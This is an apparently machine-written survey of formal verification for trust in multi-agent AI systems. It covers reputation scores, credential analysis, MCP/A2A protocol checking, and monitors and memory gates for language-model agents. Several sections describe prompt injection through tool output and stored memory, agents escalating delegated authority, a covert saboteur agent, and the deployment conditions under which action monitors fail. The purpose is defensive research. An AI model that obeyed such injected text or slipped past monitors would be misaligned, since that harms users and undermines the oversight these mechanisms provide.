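# Formal Verification of Trust Mechanisms in Multi-Agent AI Systems

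## What a proof about trust has to state

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, robots or people that act in a shared environment, each with its own information and often its own aims. These agents frequently have to rely on one another. When a purchasing agent pays before the goods arrive, or a planning agent hands a sub-task to another program and acts on the answer, the agent that moves first takes a risk. A trust mechanism is the set of rules the system uses to record, update and act on trust between agents, so that each can decide when the risk is worth taking.

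Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. The proof concerns a mathematical model of the system and covers every case the model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for how AI agents should hand work to one another, bases the level of oversight for each agent on how much it is trusted. Agents with low trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. Under rules like these, a trust mechanism that gives an agent an undeserved high score removes supervision the agent needs.

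### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the truster, the agent that decides whether to rely on another, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, the agent relied upon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction and adds that the two ideally go together.

*Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra et al., 2021) turns the distinction into a definition for teams of people and machines. It defines the trust of x in y as x's belief about how trustworthy y is towards x. Trustworthiness is defined relative to x because an agent may serve one partner faithfully and another badly. Trust is appropriate when x's belief matches y's actual trustworthiness towards x. For example, if x lets y drive and y lacks the skill, x over-trusts y and may end up in a crash. If y is a good driver and x refuses the ride, x under-trusts y and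 has to walk.

In this definition, the belief is much easier to prove things about than the trustee's conduct. The belief is usually a number or a record inside a program, and the designer chose the rules that change it. The trustee's conduct is outside the program, and the mechanism can at most influence it.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, sort trust in technology into three categories. Credentials-based trust comes from computer security. An agent presents evidence of its authority, such as a signed certificate, and a program checks it against a rule. Programs can exchange and evaluate credentials mechanically, and one holder can delegate access to the next (Jøsang 2009, lecture slides). Experience-based trust relies on a record of past dealings, which the mechanism reduces to a trust score. A score that pools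 reports from several agents is a reputation. Cognitive trust is closer to what people mean by the word. The truster holds beliefs about whether the trustee is able to do a task (competence) and whether it is willing to (disposition), and a suitable logic can express both.

Real designs mix these. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, for example, describes a form of reputation made of signed credentials, each issued by another agent about a particular kind of work.

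Researchers also disagree about how much past experience is worth. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, object that a delivery vehicle with a spotless record may have a nearly flat battery today. They would have the truster check what the trustee can do now and what it has committed to do. The objection seems right, but their model assumes that agents share information and know one another's abilities perfectly. Strangers on an open network rarely do, which is largely why trust scores based on experience exist.

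### Trust as a moving system

Trust changes as agents interact, and those changes affect which agents interact next. *Modeling and Verification of Trust and Reputation Systems*, by Aldini, gives a simple model of this process. Each state of the model contains every agent's position in its protocol and a table of how much each agent trusts each other agent. An agent interacts only when its trust meets a set threshold. After an interaction, both agents raise or lower their trust by a fixed amount, but trust cannot go past either end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, for example, a trust score of 10 stays at 10 after another good interaction.

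Huang and colleagues use a richer model, the stochastic multiplayer game. In every state each agent picks an action, and the combination of actions determines the probabilities of the possible next states. An agent's strategy is a function from everything that has happened so far to its next action, possibly with some randomness. A behaviour assumption can then be defined precisely as a restriction on which strategies the agents may follow. With no restriction, a trustee may do anything, including studying its own score and cheating when it does the most harm.

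A proof about trust dynamics therefore has five parts:

1. The state, meaning everything that the model records at one moment, trust scores included.
2. The update rule, which turns the old score and a new observation into the new score.
3. The behaviour assumption.
4. The property that the proof establishes.
5. The argument that the model matches the running system.

The fifth part is seldom entirely a theorem. An engineer can prove that code computes a given formula, but no proof about the code can establish how a stranger's agent will act. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two language models from the same provider and model family in identical mechanisms. One bid truthfully every time in the auction task, yet the two models' strategic behaviour differed dramatically. The paper warns that upgrading the underlying model could change the incentives of every negotiation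 without any signal at the protocol level. Two models are a small sample, but one such pair is enough to show that a theorem about rational bidders does not automatically apply to whatever software is bidding.

### What a proof can establish

A safety property requires that a bad state never occur. In the model of Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, for example, no agent ever records trust in itself to deliver its own task. One finite run that reached the bad state would refute the claim that the property holds.

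Convergence means that a quantity, such as a truster's score for a trustee, settles towards one value in the long run instead of fluctuating forever. The limit may be a bad one, since a network in which every agent has permanently stopped cooperating has also converged. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (2014) guards against such a limit by setting a small positive minimum for every score. Without it, a neighbour's score could decay to zero under the paper's update rule, and the agent would never choose to share with that neighbour again.

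A probability bound gives a minimum or maximum probability for an event, as in "with probability at least 0.99, an honest seller still has a score above 0.8 after a thousand sales". A proof of such a bound has to specify the source of the randomness, whether faulty parts, noisy observations or the agents' own choices.

A mechanism resists manipulation if no participant can gain by exploiting its rules. For example, it might guarantee that a seller cannot raise its own score by reporting on itself, even under false identities. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody gains by misreporting what they know or want.

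Most people who ask whether a trust score works probably want to know whether it is accurate. A trustee that keeps nine promises out of ten should end up with a score near 0.9. This is what Centeio Jorge and colleagues call appropriate trust, though they concede that a criterion for the right level of belief is difficult to formalise and to measure. It is easy to prove the other properties without proving accuracy. For example, a useless rule that gives every agent a score of 0.5 forever is still safe, convergent and impossible to manipulate.

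### How the proofs work

In model checking, the modeller describes the system as a set of states and transitions and writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". A program then examines every reachable state. If the property fails, the program can usually return a path that leads to the failure, which is often its most useful output. Aldini adds statements of the form "I's trust in J is at least k" to such a logic, so that a formula can combine trust levels with actions. The main limit is the number of states. If one customer and three providers score each other from 0 to 10, the six scores have 11⁶, or about 1.77 million, combinations, not counting the steps of the protocol. A positive result also covers only the number of agents and the settings that the modeller entered. Huang and colleagues prove that checking their full logic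 is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case, because beliefs in it depend on an unlimited history, but they identify restricted versions that an algorithm can handle.

With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or, increasingly, another program writes the proof and the assistant checks each step. The proof can cover any number of agents and an infinite range of scores, but it takes much more labour. Rodin, the toolkit that Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah used, works in a related way. It takes a model in the Event-B language and generates "proof obligations", one for each pairing of an event with a property that the event must preserve. Rodin proved the obligation about self-trust automatically, but only because the event that records trust has an explicit condition against self-trust. Without such conditions, the obligations fail. The check is still useful because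 it runs again whenever somebody adds detail to the model. It does not cover the battery, because the list of which vehicle can deliver what is an input that Rodin cannot compare with the actual vehicle.

The third method is to prove a theorem by hand, for other people to read. It suits convergence results and probability bounds, which involve limits and random processes that a finite search cannot cover. Its weakness is that assumptions may be stated only in the surrounding text, where a hurried reader can miss them.

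### One score, three claims

A small formula is enough to show how much the behaviour assumption matters. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online markets. After r good and s bad outcomes, the trustee's score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The formula has a statistical basis. Suppose that before any dealings the truster considers every reliability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After r good and s bad outcomes, its belief follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the score is the mean of that distribution. A newcomer scores 1/2, and an agent with seven good outcomes and one bad scores 8/10. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still presents the formula as an example of a reputation model, and *MiniRep* (2026) uses it as a baseline for weighting AI agents that debate a question.

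Here, the state is the pair (r, s), and the update rule adds 1 to r after a good outcome and 1 to s after a bad one.

The score always lies strictly between 0 and 1 because the numerator is at least 1 and the denominator exceeds it by s + 1. This proof assumes nothing about how agents behave, so it holds even if the trustee cheats, the trustee reads the formula and plans around it, or every report is a lie.

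The claim that the score approaches the trustee's true reliability makes sense only if a true reliability exists, so we assume that each outcome is good with the same probability p, independently of the others. With n = r + s, the law of large numbers implies that r/n tends to p with probability 1. The score differs from r/n by at most 1/(n + 2), so it also tends to p. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that r/n misses p by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), which is under 1.4 per cent for a thousand outcomes and a margin of 0.05.

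The result fails without the assumption. If a trustee behaves well once, badly twice, well four times, badly eight times, and so on, its score swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

Pooling reports requires a further assumption about the reporters. Jøsang and Ismail combine feedback by adding it up, and they note that the sources must be independent. Under their method, eight fabricated positive reports raise a newcomer's trust score from 0.5 to 0.9.

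A truster wants to know that a trustee with a high score will behave well next time, but this does not follow from the score. A seller could watch its own public score, deal honestly when the score is below 0.9, and cheat otherwise. The score would converge to 0.9, which is also the seller's true long-run share of honest deals, so the score would be accurate by the usual standard. But a buyer who deals only with sellers scoring at least 0.9 would deal with this one only when it is about to cheat.

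Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by praising each other. The scoring favours such plans, since after 98 good outcomes and no bad ones the score is 0.99, and one fraud lowers it only to 0.98. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* makes the more general criticism that scores which sum or average the whole past leave room for cheating later.

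*Towards Trust and Reputation as a Service in a Blockchain-based Decentralized Marketplace* (2024) shows that a seller's expected score after any number of further transactions equals her score today. The derivation is correct, but the result could easily mislead because it treats transactions as balls drawn from an urn and so doesn't account for sellers who plan their behavior.

Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor. Before each new outcome, the system multiplies r and s by a number λ below 1, so that old conduct fades. This changes what can be proved. With λ = 0.9, the total evidence never exceeds 10, and even a flawless trustee cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92. One bad outcome now lowers that trustee's score to about 0.83, a much sharper response than before. But the score no longer converges if the trustee has a constant reliability short of perfection; it fluctuates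 indefinitely. A seller who cheats at a threshold is still possible, though the threshold is lower.

Finally, a proof has to state whether code or a language model computes the trust score. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated repeatedly while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. In one version, the model counted good and bad observations, and a fixed rule computed the beta score from them, with forgetting. In two others, the model produced a rating between 0 and 1, averaged it with the old score and reported the result itself. Such an average should always lie between 0 and 1, but the running system guarantees this only if the model calculates correctly or separate code checks the result.

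The beta score reliably identified the saboteur in every condition that Sarker and colleagues tested. But agents given accurate scores without instructions on how to use them did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without scores. With explicit guidance, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

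## Delegated credentials and the question of who could ever gain access

Credential rules avoid the difficulties of scoring because they keep no record of conduct. An agent gets access if it can show the right signed statements. But an agent that accepts credentials from a partner lets the partner decide who gets in, so it is uncertain who will be able to show the right statements next month.

*Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough) presents RT, a family of languages for writing such rules. Its motivating example is a bookshop that wants to give a discount to students of a nearby university. Some earlier credential systems could not express "anyone who is a student". One workaround was for the university to pass the shop's discount on to each student separately, then repeat the process for the next shop. In RT, the shop writes one statement that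 refers to the university's list of students.

### Four forms of statement

A role in RT is a named set of agents. For example, Clinic.doctor is the set of agents that the clinic calls doctors. Only the clinic can define this role, normally by signing statements with its private key. Permissions are roles too, so membership in Hospital.records can represent the right to read a hospital's patient records.

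Suppose the hospital wants to accept the doctors that a clinic names, provided that the medical board has licensed them. It can do this with one statement of each form:

- Direct membership: `Hospital.partner ← Clinic` puts the clinic on the hospital's list of partners.
- Inclusion: `Hospital.licensed ← Board.licensed` copies everyone on the board's list to the hospital's list, so the board now controls who is on it.
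- Linked role: `Hospital.visitor ← Hospital.partner.doctor` admits as a visitor anyone whom any partner calls a doctor.
- Intersection: `Hospital.records ← Hospital.visitor ∩ Hospital.licensed` gives access to agents who are on both lists.

The hospital could have written `Hospital.visitor ← Clinic.doctor` instead of using a linked role. The linked role makes it easier to add a second clinic, which needs only one new entry in the partner list.

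The hospital also adds its own physician, Ana, directly to Hospital.records. The clinic names Ben and Cleo as doctors, and the board has licensed Ana and Ben. A program finds out who has access by applying all nine statements repeatedly until nothing new follows. The clinic is a partner, so Ben and Cleo are visitors. Of the two, only Ben is licensed, so he and Ana can read the records.

### What other agents could change

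This answer holds only for now, since the clinic may name new doctors and the board may withdraw a licence. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough's *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* develops security analysis, a way to reason about such changes.

The analysis starts from a policy, which is the set of all the agents' statements, and a restriction rule, which lists the growth-restricted roles and the shrink-restricted roles. Nobody may add statements that define a growth-restricted role or remove statements that define a shrink-restricted role. All other changes are allowed, any number of times. A policy is reachable if these changes can produce it. One can then ask whether a condition holds in at least one reachable policy or in all of them.

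The hospital would normally put its own roles on both lists. It can still change those roles, but it must rerun the analysis first. The clinic's and the board's roles go on neither list, because the hospital doesn't control them.

The clinic can name any number of new doctors, so infinitely many policies are reachable. For simple questions, it is enough to check the two extremes because RT is monotonic. A new statement can add members to a role but never remove any, since the language cannot express exclusions such as "everyone except Cleo".

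The least permissive policy is the one left after removing every statement that somebody is free to withdraw. The clinic's two statements and the board's two disappear, and the hospital's five remain. These five are enough to give Ana access, and every reachable policy contains them, so Ana has access in all of them. Ben's access isn't guaranteed, because either the clinic or the board can end it by withdrawing its statements.

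The most permissive policy would put everyone in every unrestricted role, which would take infinitely many statements. Li and colleagues avoid this by using a single invented agent to represent any stranger. They prove that if one agent unknown to the current policy could enter a role, then anyone could. In the example, the stranger can be in Clinic.doctor and Board.licensed, and therefore in Hospital.records. So Eve, who is unknown to the hospital, could one day read the records if both the clinic and the board let her in. Restricting the hospital's own roles does not keep strangers out, because the clinic can put anyone in Hospital.visitor even though that role is growth-restricted.

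Suppose the hospital assumes that the board will license nobody new for now, and so marks Board.licensed as growth-restricted. Ana and Ben are then the only licensed agents in the most permissive policy, so nobody else can ever read the records, no matter whom the clinic declares to be a doctor.

Both computations are fast. Each statement becomes a logical rule with at most two blanks, and the number of agents who could fill each blank is at most proportional to the policy's size, n. There are therefore on the order of n × n² = n³ filled-in rules, and the running time is proportional to that number. Doubling the size of the policy multiplies the worst-case work by about eight. Li and colleagues also show how to decide in polynomial time whether there could ever be nobody with access, and whether two roles could ever share a member.

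### When the extremes are not enough

Li and colleagues admit that "Could Eve ever get access?" is an awkward question to build a policy on, because the hospital would have to list everyone it wants to keep out. Requiring everyone who can read the records to have a licence is more natural. Checking this requirement means answering a containment question: does Board.licensed include all of Hospital.records in every reachable policy?

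Checking only the least and most permissive policies can give the wrong answer here. Suppose the hospital removed Ana's entry and the licence check, so that visitors needed only the clinic's word to get in. Under the least permissive policy, nobody can read the records, so it is trivially true that every reader has a licence. Under the most permissive policy, this is also true, because everybody has a licence. But it is false under a policy in between, where the clinic names someone whom the board has not licensed.

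The original nine statements also fail the test, because the hospital gave Ana access directly. If the board withdrew her licence, she would still be able to read the records. The problem is not visible in today's policy because Ana currently has a licence. The hospital can fix it by moving her to a role called Hospital.staff and giving access only to agents who are in both Hospital.staff and Hospital.licensed. Anyone who can read the records must then be on the board's list, so containment holds. However, Ana's access is no longer guaranteed, because the board can now take it away.

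How hard containment is to decide depends on which forms of statement the language allows. *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* gives these results:

| Forms of statement allowed | Difficulty of deciding containment |
|---|---|
| Direct membership and inclusion | Polynomial time |
| Direct membership, inclusion and intersection | coNP-complete |
| Direct membership, inclusion and linked roles | PSPACE-complete |
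| All four | PSPACE-hard, and within coNEXP |

With intersection, any failure of containment has a short counterexample, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. This is because intersection lets policies encode logical formulas. An intersection acts as "and" and several statements about the same role act as "or", so deciding containment is as hard as deciding whether a formula is always true.

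PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but all known methods can take exponential time. Linked roles make the problem this hard because they can be chained, as in "the doctors of the partners of the partners". Each way into a role then corresponds to a string of names, and a program has to compare two possibly infinite sets of strings. Much of the difficulty arises because other agents are free to add statements. If no role in the policy may grow, the problem is only coNP-complete, even with linked roles.

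The paper left the exact difficulty open for the full language. Its proof does not rule out that a counterexample may have to be exponentially large. These are worst cases, and Li and colleagues expect approximate methods to settle most practical policies, though they did not test this.

### Why the access matrix is harder

The existence of algorithms for these questions was something of a surprise, because the best-known earlier result on access control was negative. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) modelled access rights as a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the user or process has over the object. Commands change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For example,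 one command might let the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system.

Their proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is a user, and each user "owns" the next, which keeps the cells in order. A user's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's internal state. Each move of the machine is a command, and when the machine runs off the end of the used tape, a command creates another user. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the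 machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every system of commands.

This rules out a general method, but it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but they thought such systems too limited to be of much interest. Even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two operations.

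The ability to delete rights does not explain why the question is easier in RT, because the access-matrix question remains undecidable in the monotonic case, where rights cannot be deleted, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Creation matters more, since without commands that create users or objects, the table has finitely many possible states and safety becomes decidable, although still PSPACE-complete. But new agents can appear without limit in RT as well, so creation cannot be the whole explanation.

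Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the commands. In the access matrix, the designer can write any commands, and enough of them can simulate a computer. RT has only four forms of statement. Its restriction rules are also fixed in advance, so whether a role may grow never depends on who is in it at the time. A program can therefore compute the most permissive policy directly, without exploring the order in which changes happen.

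Organisations often want rules that depend on the current state, such as "only a current manager may appoint a deputy". *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* (Becker, 2009) offers a language for such rules and two methods for analysing them. One uses AI planning to search for a way to reach a given state, but works only in finite domains. The other uses automated theorem proving. Jha, Li and colleagues found that security analysis for role-based access control, where administrators assign users and permissions to roles, is PSPACE-complete in general and takes polynomial time in two restricted cases.

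The 1976 paper also shows how long a mistake can go unnoticed in a proof written for human readers. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li report two errors in the paper that, to their knowledge, nobody had pointed out before. One is the false assumption, in the argument about single-operation systems, that those systems are monotonic. The main undecidability theorem still holds.

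### What the proof assumes about the agents

Security analysis is a proof about trust dynamics in the sense of the previous section. The state is the set of statements, and each step adds or removes some. The behaviour assumption is the restriction rule, which is very weak. The answers hold even if the clinic is careless, hostile or conspiring with the board, because the analysis allows for every statement that either of them could issue or withdraw. It also covers existing statements that the hospital has not yet seen.

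The agents who control restricted roles do have to cooperate. Li and colleagues suggest that a security officer list questions with their acceptable answers, and that nobody change a restricted role if the change would produce an unacceptable answer. This procedure can also enforce rules that RT cannot express. For example, a company may want to ensure that nobody can both order goods and approve the payment, but RT is monotonic, so no RT statement can keep a person out of a role.

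The gap between the model and the real system comes mostly from how keys are protected and how words are used. Anyone who steals the clinic's private key can sign whatever the clinic could sign. The clinic might also use "doctor" for anyone with a doctorate. If the board's list covers pharmacists too, the hospital's policy would then let in a licensed pharmacist with a PhD in chemistry. Li and colleagues propose shared vocabulary documents that explain in ordinary language when an agent should issue each credential, but the proof cannot establish whether the clinic's staff follow them.

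Even if all of this works, the analysis establishes only who may be relied upon. Every answer above would stay the same if Ben read the patient records and sold them, even if Ben were a language-model agent acting on permissions delegated by another agent. The hospital trusts the clinic's judgement when it accepts the clinic's doctors, but RT does not track how good that judgement has been. If the clinic has named ten impostors, its next statement still counts as much as its first until someone at the hospital removes the clinic from the partner list.

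## Protocols between language-model agents, MCP and A2A

Language-model agents now commonly use two open standards to reach tools and one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to outside software such as databases and payment systems. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects one agent to another. For example, a company's purchasing assistant might use MCP to pay invoices through a banking tool, and A2A to get a quote from a freight company's agent.

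### What the standards leave to the application

An MCP server offers tools a model can call, resources it can read, and ready-made prompts. The protocol specifies the format of requests and, since March 2025, a way to authenticate them. But a tool's output is often ordinary text, which the model reads alongside its instructions. The model may therefore obey a command hidden in an invoice, for example, which is known as prompt injection. Ordinary defences don't handle this well. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) points out that a firewall cannot evaluate what a message means, and a filter on the model's text cannot predict what a tool call will lead to.

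The November 2025 MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) includes principles of consent. For instance, users must explicitly approve any request from a server to run their model. But the specification also states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level, and it recommends that developers build consent and access controls into their own applications.

The July 2026 version of MCP tightened the handling of credentials. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, clients must now check which server issued an authorization response if the response names one, and credentials stay bound to the server that issued them. This makes it harder to misuse a credential from one setting in another. However, shortly before the release, SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* described the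 overhaul as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes how "potentially opaque" agents can work together without seeing each other's internal state. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and explains how to contact it. The owner can sign the card so that anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. Before signing, a program puts the card's contents in a fixed order with fixed spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes to sign.

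An impostor can also sign a card with its own key, so the purchasing assistant needs a list of accepted keys beforehand, and A2A leaves the choice of keys to the operator. Even a genuine signature shows only who signed the card and that nobody has altered it. The vendor guide *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* acknowledges that a signature is not evidence that the agent is safe or reliable, and notes that each server sets its own rules for what an authenticated caller may do.

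### Turning a specification into something a program can check

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, examined MCP, A2A and three less widely known agent protocols to find out what their specifications fail to rule out. They divide the job of an agent protocol into six layers:

1. Secure transport.
2. Message format.
3. Sessions and recovery from errors.
4. Identity, capabilities and trust.
5. Consent and the handling of meaningful text.
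6. Audit.

In a layer-by-layer comparison of four of the protocols, only secure transport was complete in all four. The protocols inherit it from the ordinary web.

Zheng and Zhang then wrote eleven principles as invariants in TLA+, a formal language that describes a system by its starting states and permitted steps. An invariant is a formula that must be true in every reachable state, so each principle is a safety property.

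| Principle | What must always hold |
|---|---|
| Identity | No action by an unauthenticated agent succeeds |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties each list of capabilities to the agent that declared it |
| Delegation | No agent delegates a capability outside its own original set |
| Prompt integrity | Outside text cannot change the agent's controlling instructions |
| Consent | The user agrees before any sensitive operation |
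| Audit | The log has at least as many records as there were messages |
| Secure failure | After an error, the most restrictive behaviour applies |
| Credentials | A closed session has no valid credentials |
| Message format | Every message has a defined structure and a valid type |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover suspension, resumption and error recovery |
| Composition | The other properties survive when protocols share infrastructure |

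The delegation principle, for example, becomes this formula for any two different agents a and b:

`delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]`

Suppose the purchasing assistant can request quotes and make payments, and it delegates payment to a freight agent that originally could only give quotes. The formula still holds. If the freight agent then passes the payment capability to a customs agent, the formula fails because payment was not in the freight agent's original set, even if the company wanted the customs agent to be paid this way. The formula is stricter than the principle as stated in words, which only requires that passing on a capability must not widen it. The audit formula is too weak. It compares two totals, so a log that records one message twice and omits another would pass.

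To build the models, Zheng and Zhang first extracted the rules from each specification, including 37 from MCP's documents, and marked each one as required, recommended, optional or missing. They also labelled each step in the models as something the protocol permits, something that can go wrong by accident, or something an attacker can do. These labels show whether a violation needed an attacker, which is important because the model checker will find a violation in almost any model if the modeller gives the attacker enough power.

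The model checker checks one invariant at a time. When it finds a violation, a second program turns the steps that led to it into real calls to the protocol's software, runs them in order and checks the same property on the running system. If the software misbehaves as the model predicted, the fault is real, even if the model was crude. If it doesn't, the mismatch may come from a mistake in the model, an ambiguous specification, or software that is stricter than its specification.

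The model checker found 33 violations in 55 combinations of five protocols and eleven principles. Many of them are gaps in a protocol's design rather than programming errors. A2A's specification, for example, didn't limit what an agent may delegate, so software could violate the delegation principle while following the specification. Zheng and Zhang distinguish these gaps from cases where software ignores an explicit requirement.

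Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on real software, but they describe the findings as preliminary and are withholding details until the developers have had time to respond. Outsiders therefore can't yet check most of the results. The models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities, so an invariant that held in them might still fail in a larger system. The results also apply only to the versions they examined, and MCP has changed since.

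### Why two sound protocols can fail together

To prove an invariant, one usually shows that it holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. Connecting two protocols adds the steps of the bridge, the software that passes information between them, and neither protocol's original proof covers those steps.

Suppose that MCP logged every tool call and A2A logged every delegated task. If the bridge between the two protocols delegated a payment because of a tool's answer, the logs would contain the tool call and the delegation, but neither would record the decision that connected them. The combined system would therefore lack the audit property, even though each protocol satisfies it separately.

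Consent can fail in the same way. One protocol may require the user's approval for a sensitive operation while the other has no approval step, so a request sent through the second never reaches the user. In Zheng and Zhang's main example, which is more serious, text from a tool passes through the bridge and leads an agent to delegate more authority than anyone granted it. That example starts from a weakness in one of the protocols, so it isn't purely a case of two sound protocols failing together.

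In models of five such combinations, 20 of 21 composition properties failed. None of the protocols specifies any security for bridges, so a faithful model has to let the bridge do almost anything. I would therefore not read this as a failure rate for deployed systems, since a company could build a bridge carefully even though the standards don't require it.

### Properties that nobody has checked yet

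*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes how a system that uses both MCP and A2A should behave. Its first model covers a host agent, which takes a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks and assigns these to tools or other agents. Its second model follows a single sub-task through states such as READY, DISPATCHING, IN PROGRESS and COMPLETED. The paper states 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the sub-task.

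The properties use temporal logic. AG means "in every state of every possible run", and AF means "sooner or later, on every possible run". One property says that every user request eventually gets a response:

`AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H)`

Another says that the host calls an outside tool or agent E only if E has passed validation (slightly shortened here):

`AG(invoke(E) → VM(E))`

The second property comes closest to a trust decision. VM stands for a validation module, which checks the format of an agent's data and assesses its behaviour. Allegrini and colleagues assume that this module exists and works correctly, although assessing an unfamiliar agent's behaviour is the hard part of trust. The formula therefore guarantees only that the host follows the module's result. They define VM(E) to mean that E has passed validation, so it could stay true after E's owner replaced the underlying model.

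Allegrini and colleagues do not report running a model checker on these properties, and they leave checking models derived from real code to future work. A run might well have been useful, because two of the properties may conflict. One requires every sub-task in DISPATCHING to eventually reach IN PROGRESS, and the other requires a cancelled sub-task to stay cancelled forever. They also allow cancellation "at various points" in a sub-task's life. If dispatch is one of those points, a user who cancels then makes the first property false. A model checker would find this almost at once, and the designers would then have to weaken the property or forbid cancellation at that stage.

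### Letting the model output anything

None of the proofs so far establishes much about what a language model will do, and it is hard to see how one could. Researchers usually assume that the model may output anything, and prove properties of the ordinary software that decides which outputs take effect.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes contracts that limit what agents can do when they test websites for security flaws. These agents need to do things on a client's site that would be illegal elsewhere. A contract might allow an agent to send at most 10,000 web requests, using only read requests (GET and HEAD) and contacting only subdomains of example.com. A monitor checks each attempted action against the contract and the record of past actions, then allows or blocks it.

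The main theorem says that for every finite sequence P of attempted actions, the actions that the monitor lets through satisfy the contract C:

`Run_C(P) ⊨ C`

The proof is by induction. The record starts empty, which satisfies the contract. If the monitor blocks the next action, the record doesn't change. If it allows the action, the action met the contract given everything before it, so the longer record satisfies the contract too. The proof doesn't depend on the model's reasons for acting. Malicious text on a page might lead the agent to try to send its findings to a stranger's server, or the agent might try to do so without that prompting. The monitor blocks the request in both cases because the server is outside the permitted scope.

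The theorem nearly restates what the monitor does, so almost all of the difficulty is in establishing that a real system matches the model. David and colleagues distinguish confidence in the proof from confidence that it applies to a deployment. Lean has checked that the theorem follows from the definitions, but it cannot check the conditions that a deployment must meet. Every relevant action must reach the monitor before it happens, blocked actions must not happen, and the monitor's description of each action must be correct.

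These conditions can fail in mundane ways. The example contract allows GET and HEAD requests but not POST, which can change data on the site. An engineer might put the monitor in the operating system's kernel, where encryption hides the type of request. The theorem would still be true, and Lean would still accept it, but it would no longer apply because the monitor couldn't read the request type. David and colleagues say the monitor should sit where it can read the request before encryption.

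### What a stored memory can do later

A monitor of this kind checks actions when the agent attempts them. Persistent memory creates an additional problem, because an attacker can plant an instruction in it that has no effect until a later conversation triggers it.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) controls what an agent can read from its own memory. The system labels everything by source, treating what the user types as trusted and web pages, files and tool results as untrusted. The main agent never sees untrusted text directly. It gets a handle that refers to the text, while a separate model with no access to tools reads and searches the text itself. To use that text, the agent must send the handle through a gate, which displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another model then accepts or rejects it.

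Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first, Action Integrity, says that every value the agent passes to a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments, is something the user either typed or approved at the gate, character for character, for that tool. A bank account number from a poisoned invoice therefore can't reach the payment tool unless the user approves it.

The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, is about influence. Take two runs with the same starting point, the same user input and the same random choices, but with different untrusted text in memory. If the gate displays the same things in both runs and the decisions are the same, then the agent does the same things:

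`DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)`

Here, DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and decided, and Beh is the agent's sequence of operations, tool calls and replies. The proof again goes step by step. If the agent has seen the same things in both runs, it makes the same next move, so the runs can diverge only when the gate displays something different. Hidden text can still affect the agent, but only through the gate, where someone could notice it.

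Both theorems hold for any strategy the agent might follow, but they don't guarantee that the approvals are wise. Jiang and colleagues write that trust here "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". An approval covers a value and a tool, with no limit on time or purpose. If the user approves a supplier's address for an email about delivery times, the agent may later send that supplier a confidential price list that the user typed, because the address and the price list are each permitted even though nobody approved the combination.

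Lean checked both theorems for a single user. Jiang and colleagues list what it didn't check:

- whether the deployed software matches the model;
- whether the person or model at the gate makes good decisions;
- how approvals in batches fit into a complete run (they prove this on paper);
- anything about memory shared between users, including all the probability bounds.

The Lean files are available only on request until the paper is published, so most readers have to trust the check without running it.

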